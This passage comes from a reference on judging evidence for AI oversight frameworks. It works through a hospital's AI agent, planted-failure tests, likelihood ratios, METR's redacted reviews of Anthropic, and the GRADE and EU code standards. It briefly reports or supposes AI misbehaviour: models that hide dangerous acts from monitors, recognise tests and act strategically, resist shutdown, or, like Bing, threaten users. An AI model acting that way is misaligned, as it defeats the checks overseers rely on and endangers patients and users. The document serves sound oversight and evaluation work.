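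Before the first planted-failure test, the hospital should randomly divide its 32 known hazards into two halves, using one for testing and repairs and keeping the other for a later test. Someone other than the staff's trainer should hold the second half. If detection rises only on the first half, the staff have learned to spot those particular errors.

### Harms that nobody can put to a trial

None of these methods seem to work for the worst harms. Researchers can't cause a catastrophe for a controlled trial, and too few have happened for a back-test. Learning from mistakes may not be possible either. Mehta points out that central banks can flood the financial system with money when a bank's safeguards fail, but that there is no equivalent for a misaligned AI system that spreads.

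The objection holds for the final outcome, but a framework for preventing catastrophe consists mostly of ordinary steps. Someone has to notice a warning, pass it on and switch something off, and an organisation can test each of these steps without any danger. Treutlein and colleagues tested the first, noticing a warning, with saboteurs confined to the test.

| Part of the framework | Possible test | What remains unknown |
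|---|---|---|
| Detecting a dangerous act | Plant a harmless version and count the catches | Whether a more capable model could hide the act |
| Passing on the warning | Plant a warning at night and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act | Whether that person would believe it when stopping is very expensive |
| Switching the system off | Do it without notice | Whether a system that resisted would stop |
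| Listing the threats | Compare the list with one from an independent team | Threats that neither team has imagined |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | None, because this is a value judgement | Whether the people at risk would agree |

Failing one of these tests is much stronger evidence than passing it. If nobody can suspend an agent during a drill at three in the morning, nobody is likely to manage it in a real emergency. A pass shows only that the step worked against the failures the auditors knew how to plant. It also can't establish the very low failure rates that catastrophic risks call for. By the rule of three, staff would have to catch about 3,000 planted failures in a row to show that they miss fewer than one in 1,000, and the hospital's staff missed seven of the first 20.

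## Who reviewed the evidence and what they were shown

Staff on the hospital's wards caught 65% of the planted errors. The reviewer can use that figure because an auditor chose the errors, kept the log and handed over all of it. If the group's managers had instead run the exercise in four different months and passed on only the best result, the reviewer might see the same 65%, with the same confidence interval, but should trust it less. Managers who can drop a bad month or choose easy errors will usually have a respectable figure to report whether or not the controls work, which moves the likelihood ratio towards one.

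The power to block publication can weaken a favourable report as evidence if the group also hires several experts and doesn't disclose how many. Suppose the group hires one outside expert, who would write a favourable report 90% of the time if the framework is sound and 40% of the time if it is unsound. The likelihood ratio of a favourable report is 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. A veto doesn't change that ratio, because the group would never veto a favourable report. But suppose the group quietly hires three such experts, who judge independently, and publishes one favourable report. It will get at least one 99.9% of the time if the framework is sound and 78% of the time if it is unsound, so the ratio rises to 0.78.

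A veto over publication therefore does the most damage when outsiders don't know how many reviews a company has commissioned. Even an unused veto can do damage, because an expert who wants the report published has a reason to soften the draft.

### The terms of METR's work with Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence several times in 2026, on terms that varied considerably. Its October review of the section on misaligned models relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review but allowed it, although the review was critical.

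METR had far more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which asks how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the access exceeded METR's expectations, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests.

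| Question | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What could the reviewer see? | Anthropic's internal report | Internal data and staff interviews, except where Anthropic declined a request |
| Who could withhold material from readers? | Anthropic, which left some examples out of its public report | Anthropic, which could redact anything non-public |
| Who could stop publication? | Anthropic | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions |
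| Who paid? | METR takes no payment for such work | METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (use of its models) |
| What could the reviewer lose by giving offence? | Future access | Future access |

Access has since widened. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, adds that the team has six members, who work on company hardware in office space that Anthropic provides. They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis.

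Several of the answers in the table call for follow-up questions about which requests the developer refused, whether any of the reviewers own shares in the company or hope to work there, and whether they judged the redactions or just accepted them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. For an earlier pilot report, by contrast, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both drafts can see what readers of the public one will miss.

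The public and private versions of the August 2026 *Risk Report* described the speed-up from AI differently. In the public version, Anthropic called it significant but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is below two, so the public wording was accurate, but most readers would have pictured a lower figure. METR's overall judgement, which Chan and Huamani (2026) quote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, was that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", and nobody could have learned this from that report alone.

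### What readers can still check after redaction

METR opens its November assessment by noting that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

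Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave the same reason to a House of Commons committee that had asked for the full text. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026) refused to supply it but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

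The number of redactions matters less than whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material. METR also left material out of its published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. But Lucas Sato, answering a question about the evaluation on METR's behalf, said that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. A reader could therefore check the reasoning about as well as if nothing had been redacted, which isn't true of the November assessment.

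One way to handle such a report is to work out what the published evidence supports by itself. METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. This evidence alone suggests that progress has probably sped up, though the increase might be small. METR's best guess was a factor of about two, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

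METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team that saw it was not unanimous. This makes the redactions a bigger problem than if they hid a simple count, which readers would only have to trust METR to copy correctly. Here readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is where a second opinion would be most useful.

### Publishing the evidence or protecting it

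Six weeks before the November assessment, Cotra argued that outside investigators should publish their evidence as well as their verdict. She works at METR but wrote that the views were her own. She thinks readers have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Discussing METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, she told careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Even in that investigation, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts and code.

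Her reasons are mostly practical. Companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is awkward and legally difficult. Those documents are seldom detailed enough for another company to copy what worked. Published evidence also lets scientists outside the industry take part, and they have less to gain from rapid development. Finally, it lets others check the evaluators' work. If evaluators publish only verdicts, a company can hire a friendly one and nobody will be able to tell.

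Cotra also thinks producing evidence currently matters more than verifying companies' claims. She writes that no company makes public safety claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI, and that the claims companies do make are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants investigators to form their own hypotheses about risk and look for ways to test them. METR's question about acceleration is an example of this.

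Her employer, METR, carries out such investigations and would benefit from demand for more of them, but the norm she is asking for would also expose METR's own mistakes. Her case is strongest for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. The hospital's claim that a pharmacist signs every drug order is definite enough for a reviewer to verify now, so waiting for better science would not be justified.

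One reason for confidentiality is that publishing some evidence could cause harm. Anthropic points out that some of it would help malicious actors, and that information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that detailed documents about safeguards could help people get round them. The hospital has similar reasons not to publish the exact errors its pharmacists miss, or anything that identifies a patient.

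Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is harder to assess. A method that speeds up AI research is a trade secret, and if it spread, every developer might move faster, which could be dangerous. There are therefore both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't tell which led to the redactions. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly made both arguments and conceded that METR's work had become harder to check.

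The usual compromise is controlled access, in which the developer shows everything to a few trusted people, who can report their conclusions but not what they saw. In METR's March review, for example, the reviewer read the unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

Readers now have to trust the reviewer, so somebody else should be able to check the reviewer's work in confidence. On the day he received Anthropic's refusal, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, asked for the unredacted report by 11 December. Byrne (2026) wrote that commercial secrecy may justify withholding material from the public but "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that getting any report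 requires redactions, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

Every extra reader also adds a way for secrets to leak. METR's *Updates* page lists two security incidents at the organization earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A committee of politicians and their staff might be an easier target, and would need expert help to interpret what it received.

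### Whether METR is independent enough

A sceptic can argue that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check on it, and that a company choosing its own evaluator has an obvious reason to choose a sympathetic one. Anthropic invited METR in, supplied it with tokens, and now provides desks and computers. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, singled out METR as a suitable outside evaluator in his September essay on slowing AI development.

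METR can reply that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need for Anthropic's tokens. According to its website, it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it would survive a quarrel with one of them. Its published criticisms also count in its favour, since it found one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequately supported and another understated.

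These criticisms are good evidence that METR doesn't just defer to Anthropic. They are weaker evidence that it would publish a finding that could stop a model's release, because its main conclusions about overall risk have so far agreed with Anthropic's. This agreement could mean that Anthropic was right, or that METR limited how far its criticism went. The November finding also wasn't clearly against Anthropic's interests, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and faster progress may please investors as well as alarm regulators.

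In an early statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not meant to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its work on GPT-4 and Claude had been informal pilots. It has taken on much more since then, but readers who treat its reviews as audits are still giving it a status that it once disclaimed.

Financial audit shows what that status usually requires. American companies with publicly traded shares pay their own auditors, so the law focuses on limiting the influence this gives the companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, independent directors on an audit committee hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The audit firm can't own shares in the company or keep its books, and the partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. An auditor who can't get enough evidence on an important point must qualify the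 opinion or decline to give one. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audits and can read the auditor's working papers without publishing them.

METR's payment arrangement is better than an audit firm's, but METR compares worse on almost everything else. No law requires Anthropic to give METR access or keep it as a reviewer, and no public body inspects METR's working papers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could serve a role similar to an audit committee's. The trust can request an outside review of the *Risk Report*, but as of August it had not done so, according to thezvi.

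The Frontier Model Forum expects outside assessors to judge independently, but lets developers decide when to bring them in and how deeply they look. It describes what its members currently do and doesn't present this as a standard. Its most useful contribution for a reviewer is to distinguish three jobs an outsider might do. Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning, as METR did in October. Robustness means testing the same claim by a different method of the assessor's choosing, as the hospital's auditor did by planting errors. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra staff. A company can truthfully say that outside experts "took part" when they only supplemented its work, and a reviewer should then treat the result as the company's own.

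### Three good results out of how many?

The hospital group responds to the planted errors by sending the reviewer three reports from a consultancy it hired. Each describes a surprise drill that the consultancy ran on a ward, in which staff stopped the agent's error in time. The consultancy wrote the reports without interference, but the group decided which to release.

Suppose that staff pass 80% of such drills if the controls are sound and 30% if they are unsound, and that the results are independent. If the consultancy ran only three drills, the likelihood ratio is

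(0.30/0.80)³ = 0.053.

A reviewer who thought there was a 50% chance that the controls were unsound should lower that to 5%.

The reviewer asks to see the invoice, which lists ten drills. If the group would have released three passes whenever it had at least three, the reviewer has learned only that staff passed at least three of the ten drills. The chance of that is more than 99.9% if the controls are sound and 62% if they are unsound. The ratio of the second chance to the first is 0.62, so the estimated probability that the controls are unsound falls only to 38%.

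| How the reviewer came to see three passes | Likelihood ratio | A 50% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The consultancy ran three drills and the group released them all | 0.053 | 5% |
| It ran ten, and the reviewer chose three at random | 0.053 | 5% |
| It ran ten, and the group chose three passes to release | 0.62 | 38% |
| It ran ten, and the group released every pass it had | 339 | 99.7% |

In the last row, the other seven drills must have been failures. The ratio is then 0.053 × (0.70/0.20)⁷, so the same three reports become overwhelming evidence against the controls.

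Without the invoice, the reviewer would have had to guess the number of drills. Someone who thought three and ten equally likely, and expected the group to pick the best three, should use a ratio of 0.43, which gives an estimate of 30%. Contracts, invoices and ward diaries are better sources for how many tests were run than the people who ran them, and a dated list of planned tests is better still.

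Missing results deserve suspicion because good ones are easy to release. A group with nine passes out of ten would normally say so. Readers who expect this will think worse of a group that reports only three passes, so a group with four has a reason to report the fourth. Economists call this unravelling, and in its pure form it leads readers to assume the worst about anything a group withholds.

The argument is weaker when a company has another reason to withhold information. The hospital's other seven reports might name patients, and Anthropic may have made its redactions for the reasons it gives. METR also saw the redacted evidence before it reached its conclusions, so those redactions could not hide a bad result from METR. Requests that Anthropic declined are more worrying, because nobody outside the company knows what METR would have found.

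The reviewer offers to read the seven reports at the hospital under a promise of confidentiality, which would address any concern about patients, but the group declines. The reviewer records that staff passed at least three of ten drills, a pass rate between 30% and 100%, and uses the ratio of 0.62. Even that is generous, because a group with a good record in the other seven drills could easily have proved it by accepting the offer.

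## Setting the standard of proof and reaching a verdict

The reviewer has now checked the hospital group's hazard list, rules, agent and staff, and the results are mixed. Staff caught most of the planted drug errors, for example, but hardly any of the planted errors in patients' records. Whether this evidence is good enough depends on what the board plans to do with the framework, because a mistake would do far more harm in some uses than in others.

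### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same problem when they regulate AI. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues have argued since 2024 that scientific evidence should guide AI policy, and that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments commit themselves heavily. They also want more testing and incident reporting to produce better evidence. California Governor Gavin Newsom also called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models.

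Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding evidence before regulating can become a way to delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to put off regulation long after it was needed. The available evidence is also skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Governments that need strong evidence before they can require disclosure may never get that evidence.

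Casper and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it, for example by making them register a model or report incidents. Thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because that will produce more evidence. They think requiring registration has practically no downside. That is plausible for a registration form, but less so for heavier paperwork, which can lead people to believe that somebody has dealt with a hazard when nobody has, as happened with the Nimrod.

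The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Much of this dispute is about who has to prove what. Newsom wanted evidence of danger before restricting AI, whereas a hospital patient might want evidence of safety before an agent may change records. Both positions are "evidence-based", but when there is little evidence either way, Newsom's leaves AI unrestricted and the patient's stops the agent from changing records. A reviewer can make the choice between them explicit by comparing how bad it would be to restrict a safe system with how bad it would be to allow a dangerous one.

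### Adopting a framework and relying on it

A hospital can adopt a framework provisionally, following its rules while testing them and giving the agent no extra freedom. If the rules turn out to be poor, the hospital has wasted some staff time and perhaps felt safer than it should have.

Relying on the framework means giving agents more freedom because the framework exists. For example, the board might let agents place drug orders because it expects a pharmacist to catch the bad ones, and patients get hurt if the pharmacist misses them.

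The same evidence can therefore justify adopting a framework without justifying relying on it. This resembles Casper and colleagues' distinction, because a provisional framework consists mostly of process rules that produce logs, reports and test results.

An organization that adopts a framework provisionally risks coming to rely on it without anyone deciding that it should. Staff get used to the framework, the vendor adds a feature, and a year later the agent is doing things that nobody approved. A provisional framework should have an end date, a named person who must approve any renewal, and a list of what the agent may not do in the meantime.

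### How strong the evidence has to be

Let p be the probability that the framework is inadequate, given the evidence the reviewer has seen. Let the harm from a needless delay be 1 and the harm from wrongly relying on the framework be L.

Relying on the framework has an expected cost of p × L, because it goes wrong only if the framework is inadequate. Delay has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is needless only if the framework is adequate. The board should therefore rely on the framework only if

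p × L ≤ 1 − p, which is the same as p/(1 − p) ≤ 1/L.

The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the framework is inadequate. Those odds equal the odds before the evidence, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The condition becomes

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × O).

Kaur derives the same threshold for deciding whether to release an AI model. If wrongly relying on the hospital's framework would be 100 times as harmful as needless delay, and the reviewer starts from even odds, the ratio has to fall to 1/(100 × 1) = 0.01. The ratio for the 520 clean prompts was 0.77, far above this threshold.

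| Cost of wrongly relying on the framework (needless delay = 1) | Highest acceptable chance that it is inadequate | Ratio needed from a 20% prior | From a 50% prior | From an 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |

The top row could describe provisional adoption. Suppose adopting a poor framework would be half as bad as doing without a good one. Starting from even odds, any ratio up to 2 is then acceptable, so 0.77 is good enough. The board could even adopt the framework with no evidence, since the ratio would then be 1.

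Setting the loss L is a value judgement. Delay mostly burdens the hospital's managers and errors mostly harm its patients, so the managers should not set L alone. The board should set L before seeing the results, because otherwise it may pick a figure that the evidence happens to meet.

A group can lower L by giving the agent less freedom. If the prescribing doctor has to confirm each order before it reaches the pharmacist, an error must get past one more person, and the board might reasonably set L at 10. From even odds, the evidence would then only have to reach 0.1. Restricting the agent is often quicker than collecting evidence that is ten times stronger.

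The formula also leaves out the option of running another test before deciding. If 40 hours of staff time could settle the question, a short delay does little harm and the board should usually wait for the result.

### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

A reviewer with several results will want to multiply their likelihood ratios. That works only if the results are independent once the reviewer knows whether the framework is adequate. Otherwise the second ratio has to take account of the first result:

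ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B given A.

Suppose an auditor tests a ward every month. A ward with sound controls always passes. In 15% of wards with unsound controls, staff have learned to recognise the auditor, so the ward always passes too. The other 85% have a 6% chance of passing each test.

| Tests passed in a row | Ratio if the results were independent | Actual ratio |
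|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.15 |

Repeated passes with the same auditor can't bring the ratio below 0.15, because staff may have recognised the auditor each time. Someone who multiplied the ratios from three passes would wrongly conclude that the evidence met the 0.01 threshold. A visit from a different auditor, whom staff don't recognise, would add far more evidence than a fourth visit from the same one.

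Kaur describes a similar limit for AI models that recognise tests. If a model classifies its situation as a test and then follows a single strategy throughout, all the results depend on that one classification. Adding more kinds of test can't raise the total evidence above the limit set by that classification.

Doubts about a test's validity also limit how strong its evidence can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the hospital's automated scorer can't recognise a wrong-patient order at all. If it can't, the result will be clean whether or not the agent is safe. Because of that 20% chance, even a million clean prompts would leave the ratio at 0.2 or above. To reach 0.01, the reviewer would have to be at least 99% sure that the scorer works. For high-stakes decisions, checking a test is therefore often more useful than enlarging it. Kaur similarly notes that a larger sample doesn't fix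 prompts that differ from real use.

Results about different questions shouldn't be multiplied together either. The red-team ratio of 0.77 is about the agent, and the ratio of 0.62 for the three released drills is about the staff, so their product, 0.48, doesn't describe anything. Even if it did, it would be far from 0.01.

Strong evidence on one question also can't make up for a failure on another. A hazard does no harm if somebody lists it, assigns it a control and runs the control, and the control works. Each step depends on the one before. The group named 24 of an estimated 40 hazards, so even perfect controls for all 24 would cover no more than 60% of the total.

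Kaur leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results and expert judgement. Until someone solves this, a cautious reviewer can group results that share a possible flaw, count each group once, and rate the whole claim no higher than its weakest necessary part.

### How medicine grades its evidence

Guideline panels in medicine have combined unlike kinds of evidence for decades. More than 110 organisations endorse a system called GRADE, which *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* describes. A panel gives the evidence on each question one of four grades of certainty: high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials begins at the top grade, and evidence from observational studies begins at low. The panel then considers five reasons to lower the rating, and the hospital's evidence has examples of all five:

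| Reason to lower the rating | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Nobody checked the scorer in the red-team study |
| Imprecision | The auditor planted only 20 errors, so the true catch rate is uncertain |
| Inconsistency | Staff caught 12 of 14 wrong drug orders and one of six wrong record changes |
| Indirectness | The red-team study tested the agent, but the claim is about the framework |
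| Publication bias | The group released three drill reports out of ten |

According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), a body of small studies funded by industry, which has a stake in the results, should raise suspicion of publication bias. Under the same guidance, a panel can raise the rating of well-conducted observational studies that find a large effect. Similarly, a reviewer who had no trial could still give considerable weight to a new control if the catch rate jumped from 10% to 95% when the control was introduced.

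GRADE also rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A strong recommendation means nearly all well-informed patients would choose the treatment, and a conditional one means most would. *Core GRADE 7* says panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and conditional ones when it is low. A reviewer who supports provisional adoption is making roughly a conditional recommendation.

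The rule has exceptions. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* describes five situations in which a panel may make a strong recommendation on weak evidence. Two favour a treatment, including when the illness is life-threatening, and three advise against one. The threshold formula gives similar results, since weak evidence can be enough when one kind of error would do much more harm than the other. But exceptions are easy to overuse. In earlier studies, 12% to 50% of recommendations were stronger or weaker than their evidence. Some of those may have been justified, but a reviewer who makes an exception should state the reason.

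The comparison with medicine has limits. Most AI oversight frameworks have not been tested in trials, so nearly all would start at low certainty, and the four grades would barely distinguish them. A vendor can also replace a model overnight, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial.

### What the EU code requires of a test

For AI models themselves, the nearest equivalent is the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published as *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers who sign it agree to three requirements for their model evaluations:

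- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate within the test. Developers can show this with large enough samples, scorers who don't know which result the developer wants, and checks that the model did not train on the test questions.
- **External validity** means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Developers can document how the test differs from real use.
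- **Reproducibility** means that others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

No standards for such evaluations existed when Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed these three qualities and a fourth, portability.

The hospital's red-team study would fail on internal validity because nobody checked the scorer, and on external validity because the group never compared the prompts with ward dictation. The group could easily meet the third requirement by sharing its prompts and settings.

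The code's most useful rule for the hospital is that the more a decision depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply signatories must test it. A board that relies on the pharmacist should therefore test the pharmacist's check more thoroughly than a control it could do without. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for possible mistakes and for safeguards that people get around, and consider how accurate similar assessments have been. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and they must state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

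The code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Each developer sets and justifies its own criteria, and may express its estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Two developers could comply while applying very different values of L. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page mentions a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the EU's AI Office, that is meant to keep the code's application coherent.

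The code is also mainly about models, but the hospital uses a model inside a records system and alongside pharmacists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises developers to test the whole system as well as the model, because safeguards change how it behaves. When an oversight framework is being judged, the whole system includes the staff.

### What each kind of evidence can support

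Neither GRADE nor the EU code specifies what evidence is enough for each of the four coverage levels. The table below is this reference's proposal, not an established standard. "Strong" evidence can establish a coverage level for the hazards it addresses. "Weak" evidence can change a reviewer's estimate but does not establish the level.

| Favourable evidence | Named | Assigned | Operating | Effective |
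|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework's text | Strong | Strong | None | None |
| Scenarios that the authors chose | None | Weak | None | None |
| Random scenarios from outsiders | Weak | Strong | None | None |
| A back-test on real incidents | Weak | Strong | None | Weak |
| Logs and other records | None | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| A clean red-team study without controls | None | None | Weak | Weak |
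| A clean red-team study with positive controls | None | None | Weak | Strong for the agent, none for the staff |
| Planted failures | None | Weak | Strong | Strong for the kinds of failure the auditor planted |
| A comparative trial | None | Weak | Strong | Strong, and it can show what caused the difference |

A framework's text can prove that a hazard is on its list, but only comparison with a list made by an independent team can show how much is missing. Safety cases have no row in the table because they add no observations. A safety case's conclusion should get the same rating as the weakest step it depends on.

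Any serious GRADE reason for doubt should lower a rating from "strong" to "weak". For example, evidence from planted failures would drop to "weak" if the auditor planted only three, staff knew about them, or the group chose which results to release.

The ratings apply only to good results. Bad ones can be decisive even from a weak source, such as a single scenario.

### The hospital group's result

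The reviewer now goes through the 24 hazards on the group's list. Eighteen have a control and an owner, and records show that 11 of those controls run. Six controls have also passed a test of whether they work. Five of these check for different kinds of wrong drug order, and the sixth is the procedure for suspending an agent.

| Level of coverage | Hazards | Share of about 40 | Share if the true total is between 32 and 55 |
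|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 24 | 60% | 44–75% |
| Assigned | 18 | 45% | 33–56% |
| Operating | 11 | 28% | 20–34% |
| Effective | 6 | 15% | 11–19% |

The group told its board that it covered the relevant risks. Measured against its own list, coverage was 100%. It falls to about 60% once the reviewer allows for hazards the list omits, and to about 15% if "covered" means that somebody has shown the control to work. The control claim, that all 24 listed hazards had a running control, is also false, because records support only 11.

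Even six working controls is a generous count, because the auditor planted only two or three examples of each kind of wrong order. But the 15% figure counts every hazard equally. If wrong drug orders cause most of the harm, the six controls may address much more than 15% of it.

The other checks gave these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Track record | Nobody had evaluated any of 77 similar frameworks for effectiveness |
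| Error reports from the trial | The next report has about a 15% chance of being of a new type |
| Outsiders' scenarios | The rules handled 7 of 15 |
| Red-team study | No failures in 520 prompts, a ratio of 0.77 |
| Safety case | One of the five steps needed to show sufficiency stands |
| Back-test | The rules flagged 70% of incidents and 40% of ordinary cases |
| Planted errors | Staff caught 13 of 20 |
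| Surprise drills | The group released three passes out of ten drills, a ratio of 0.62 |

The planted errors are the most informative, but the overall catch rate hides a large difference. Suppose a sound control catches 90% of errors and an unsound one catches 50%. For the drug orders, where staff caught 12 of 14, the likelihood ratio is

(0.5¹² × 0.5²)/(0.9¹² × 0.1²) = 0.022.

For the record changes, where they caught one of six, it is about 1,700. The same test gives good evidence that the pharmacists' check works and overwhelming evidence that the wards have no working check on record changes, so the reviewer should give a separate verdict on each permission.

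The 0.022 needs adjusting because the planted drug orders may have been easier to spot than real ones. If there is a 5% chance that even an unsound check would catch 90% of them, the ratio rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.022, or about 0.07. That is too high for the threshold of 0.01 that applies when L is 100, but it meets the threshold of 0.1 that applies if doctors confirm each order.

The reviewer's verdict might read:

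> The evidence does not support the coverage claim. The framework names about 60% of the serious hazards we estimate to exist, and tests have shown working controls for about 15%. The hospital may adopt the framework provisionally until 30 June 2027, because it produces useful records and is better than having no rules. Version 3.2 of the agent may prepare drug orders on weekdays if the prescribing doctor confirms each one and a pharmacist then checks it, but not at night, at weekends or during a computer outage. The agent may not change records, but it may suggest changes for a clinician to enter. We have not established whether the agent is safe or unsafe. We found no harmful output, but the test may not have been able to detect one. This verdict lapses if the vendor changes the model, the hospital gives the agent new permissions, or a serious error reaches a patient through a control that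 we rated as effective.

The time limits come from the outsiders' scenarios, in which nobody on duty at night or on weekends could suspend the agent, and from the gap in the pharmacists' log during outages. The doctor's confirmation is a judgement that has not been tested as a control. Doctors may start approving orders without reading them, so the auditor should plant errors for them as well.

The group could improve the verdict in several ways:

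| What the group does | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Assigns a control to each of the 14 known hazards that lack one | Coverage at the assigned level rises from 45% to about 80% |
| Lets the night manager suspend the agent, and passes new scenarios drawn from the 81 not yet used | Drug orders at night and at weekends |
| Adds a check on record changes, and catches errors from the half of the hazards it kept back | Permission to change records |
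| Shows pharmacists patient details that don't come from the agent, and plants orders copied from real mix-ups | The doubt about whether the planted orders were too easy |
| Runs the 520 prompts on the faulty version 2.9, and has clinicians score a sample | The weight of the red-team study |
| Lets the reviewer read the other seven drill reports | The verdict on the staff, in either direction |

Most of these steps would take days or weeks. Assigning the missing controls would raise the percentages the most, but it would protect nobody until the controls ran and worked, so the group should start with the check on record changes.

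### Whether the numbers are too precise

A critic could say that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. The reviewer chose L, the prior odds and the 5% doubt about easy errors, and another reviewer would have chosen differently. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whom Casper and colleagues quote, object more broadly that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions.

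The objection is right about some of the numbers. The 13 catches out of 20 are a count, the 40 hazards are an estimate from counts, and L is a judgement. A reviewer should label them that way and write "about six of about 40" instead of "15.0%". For catastrophic risks there may be no counts at all, and then the formula shows only how much evidence would be needed under a given view of the losses. The Frontier Model Forum describes the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature, with little scientific consensus.

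Leaving out the numbers would not remove the guesses, though. A board that allows the agent to change records has implicitly decided that the risk is worth taking, and words like "moderate" make it harder to see where two people disagree. Kaur takes a sensible approach, saying that the specific percentages in the audit of test suites depend on assumed harm rates but that the broad conclusions hold across the plausible range.

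The hospital's reviewer can check the verdict in the same way, by working out how different the guesses would have to be to change it:

- **The red-team study.** A ratio of 0.77 would be enough by itself only if L × O were 1.3 or less. Someone starting from even odds would have to think that wrongly relying on the framework is barely worse than a needless delay. With L at 100, they would have to have been about 99% sure beforehand that the framework was adequate.
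- **Changes to records.** Even a board that considered the two mistakes equally costly would have to have been more than 99.9% sure in advance that the control worked.
- **Drug orders.** If the chance that the planted orders were too easy is 10% instead of 5%, the ratio rises from 0.07 to 0.12 and no longer meets the threshold of 0.1.

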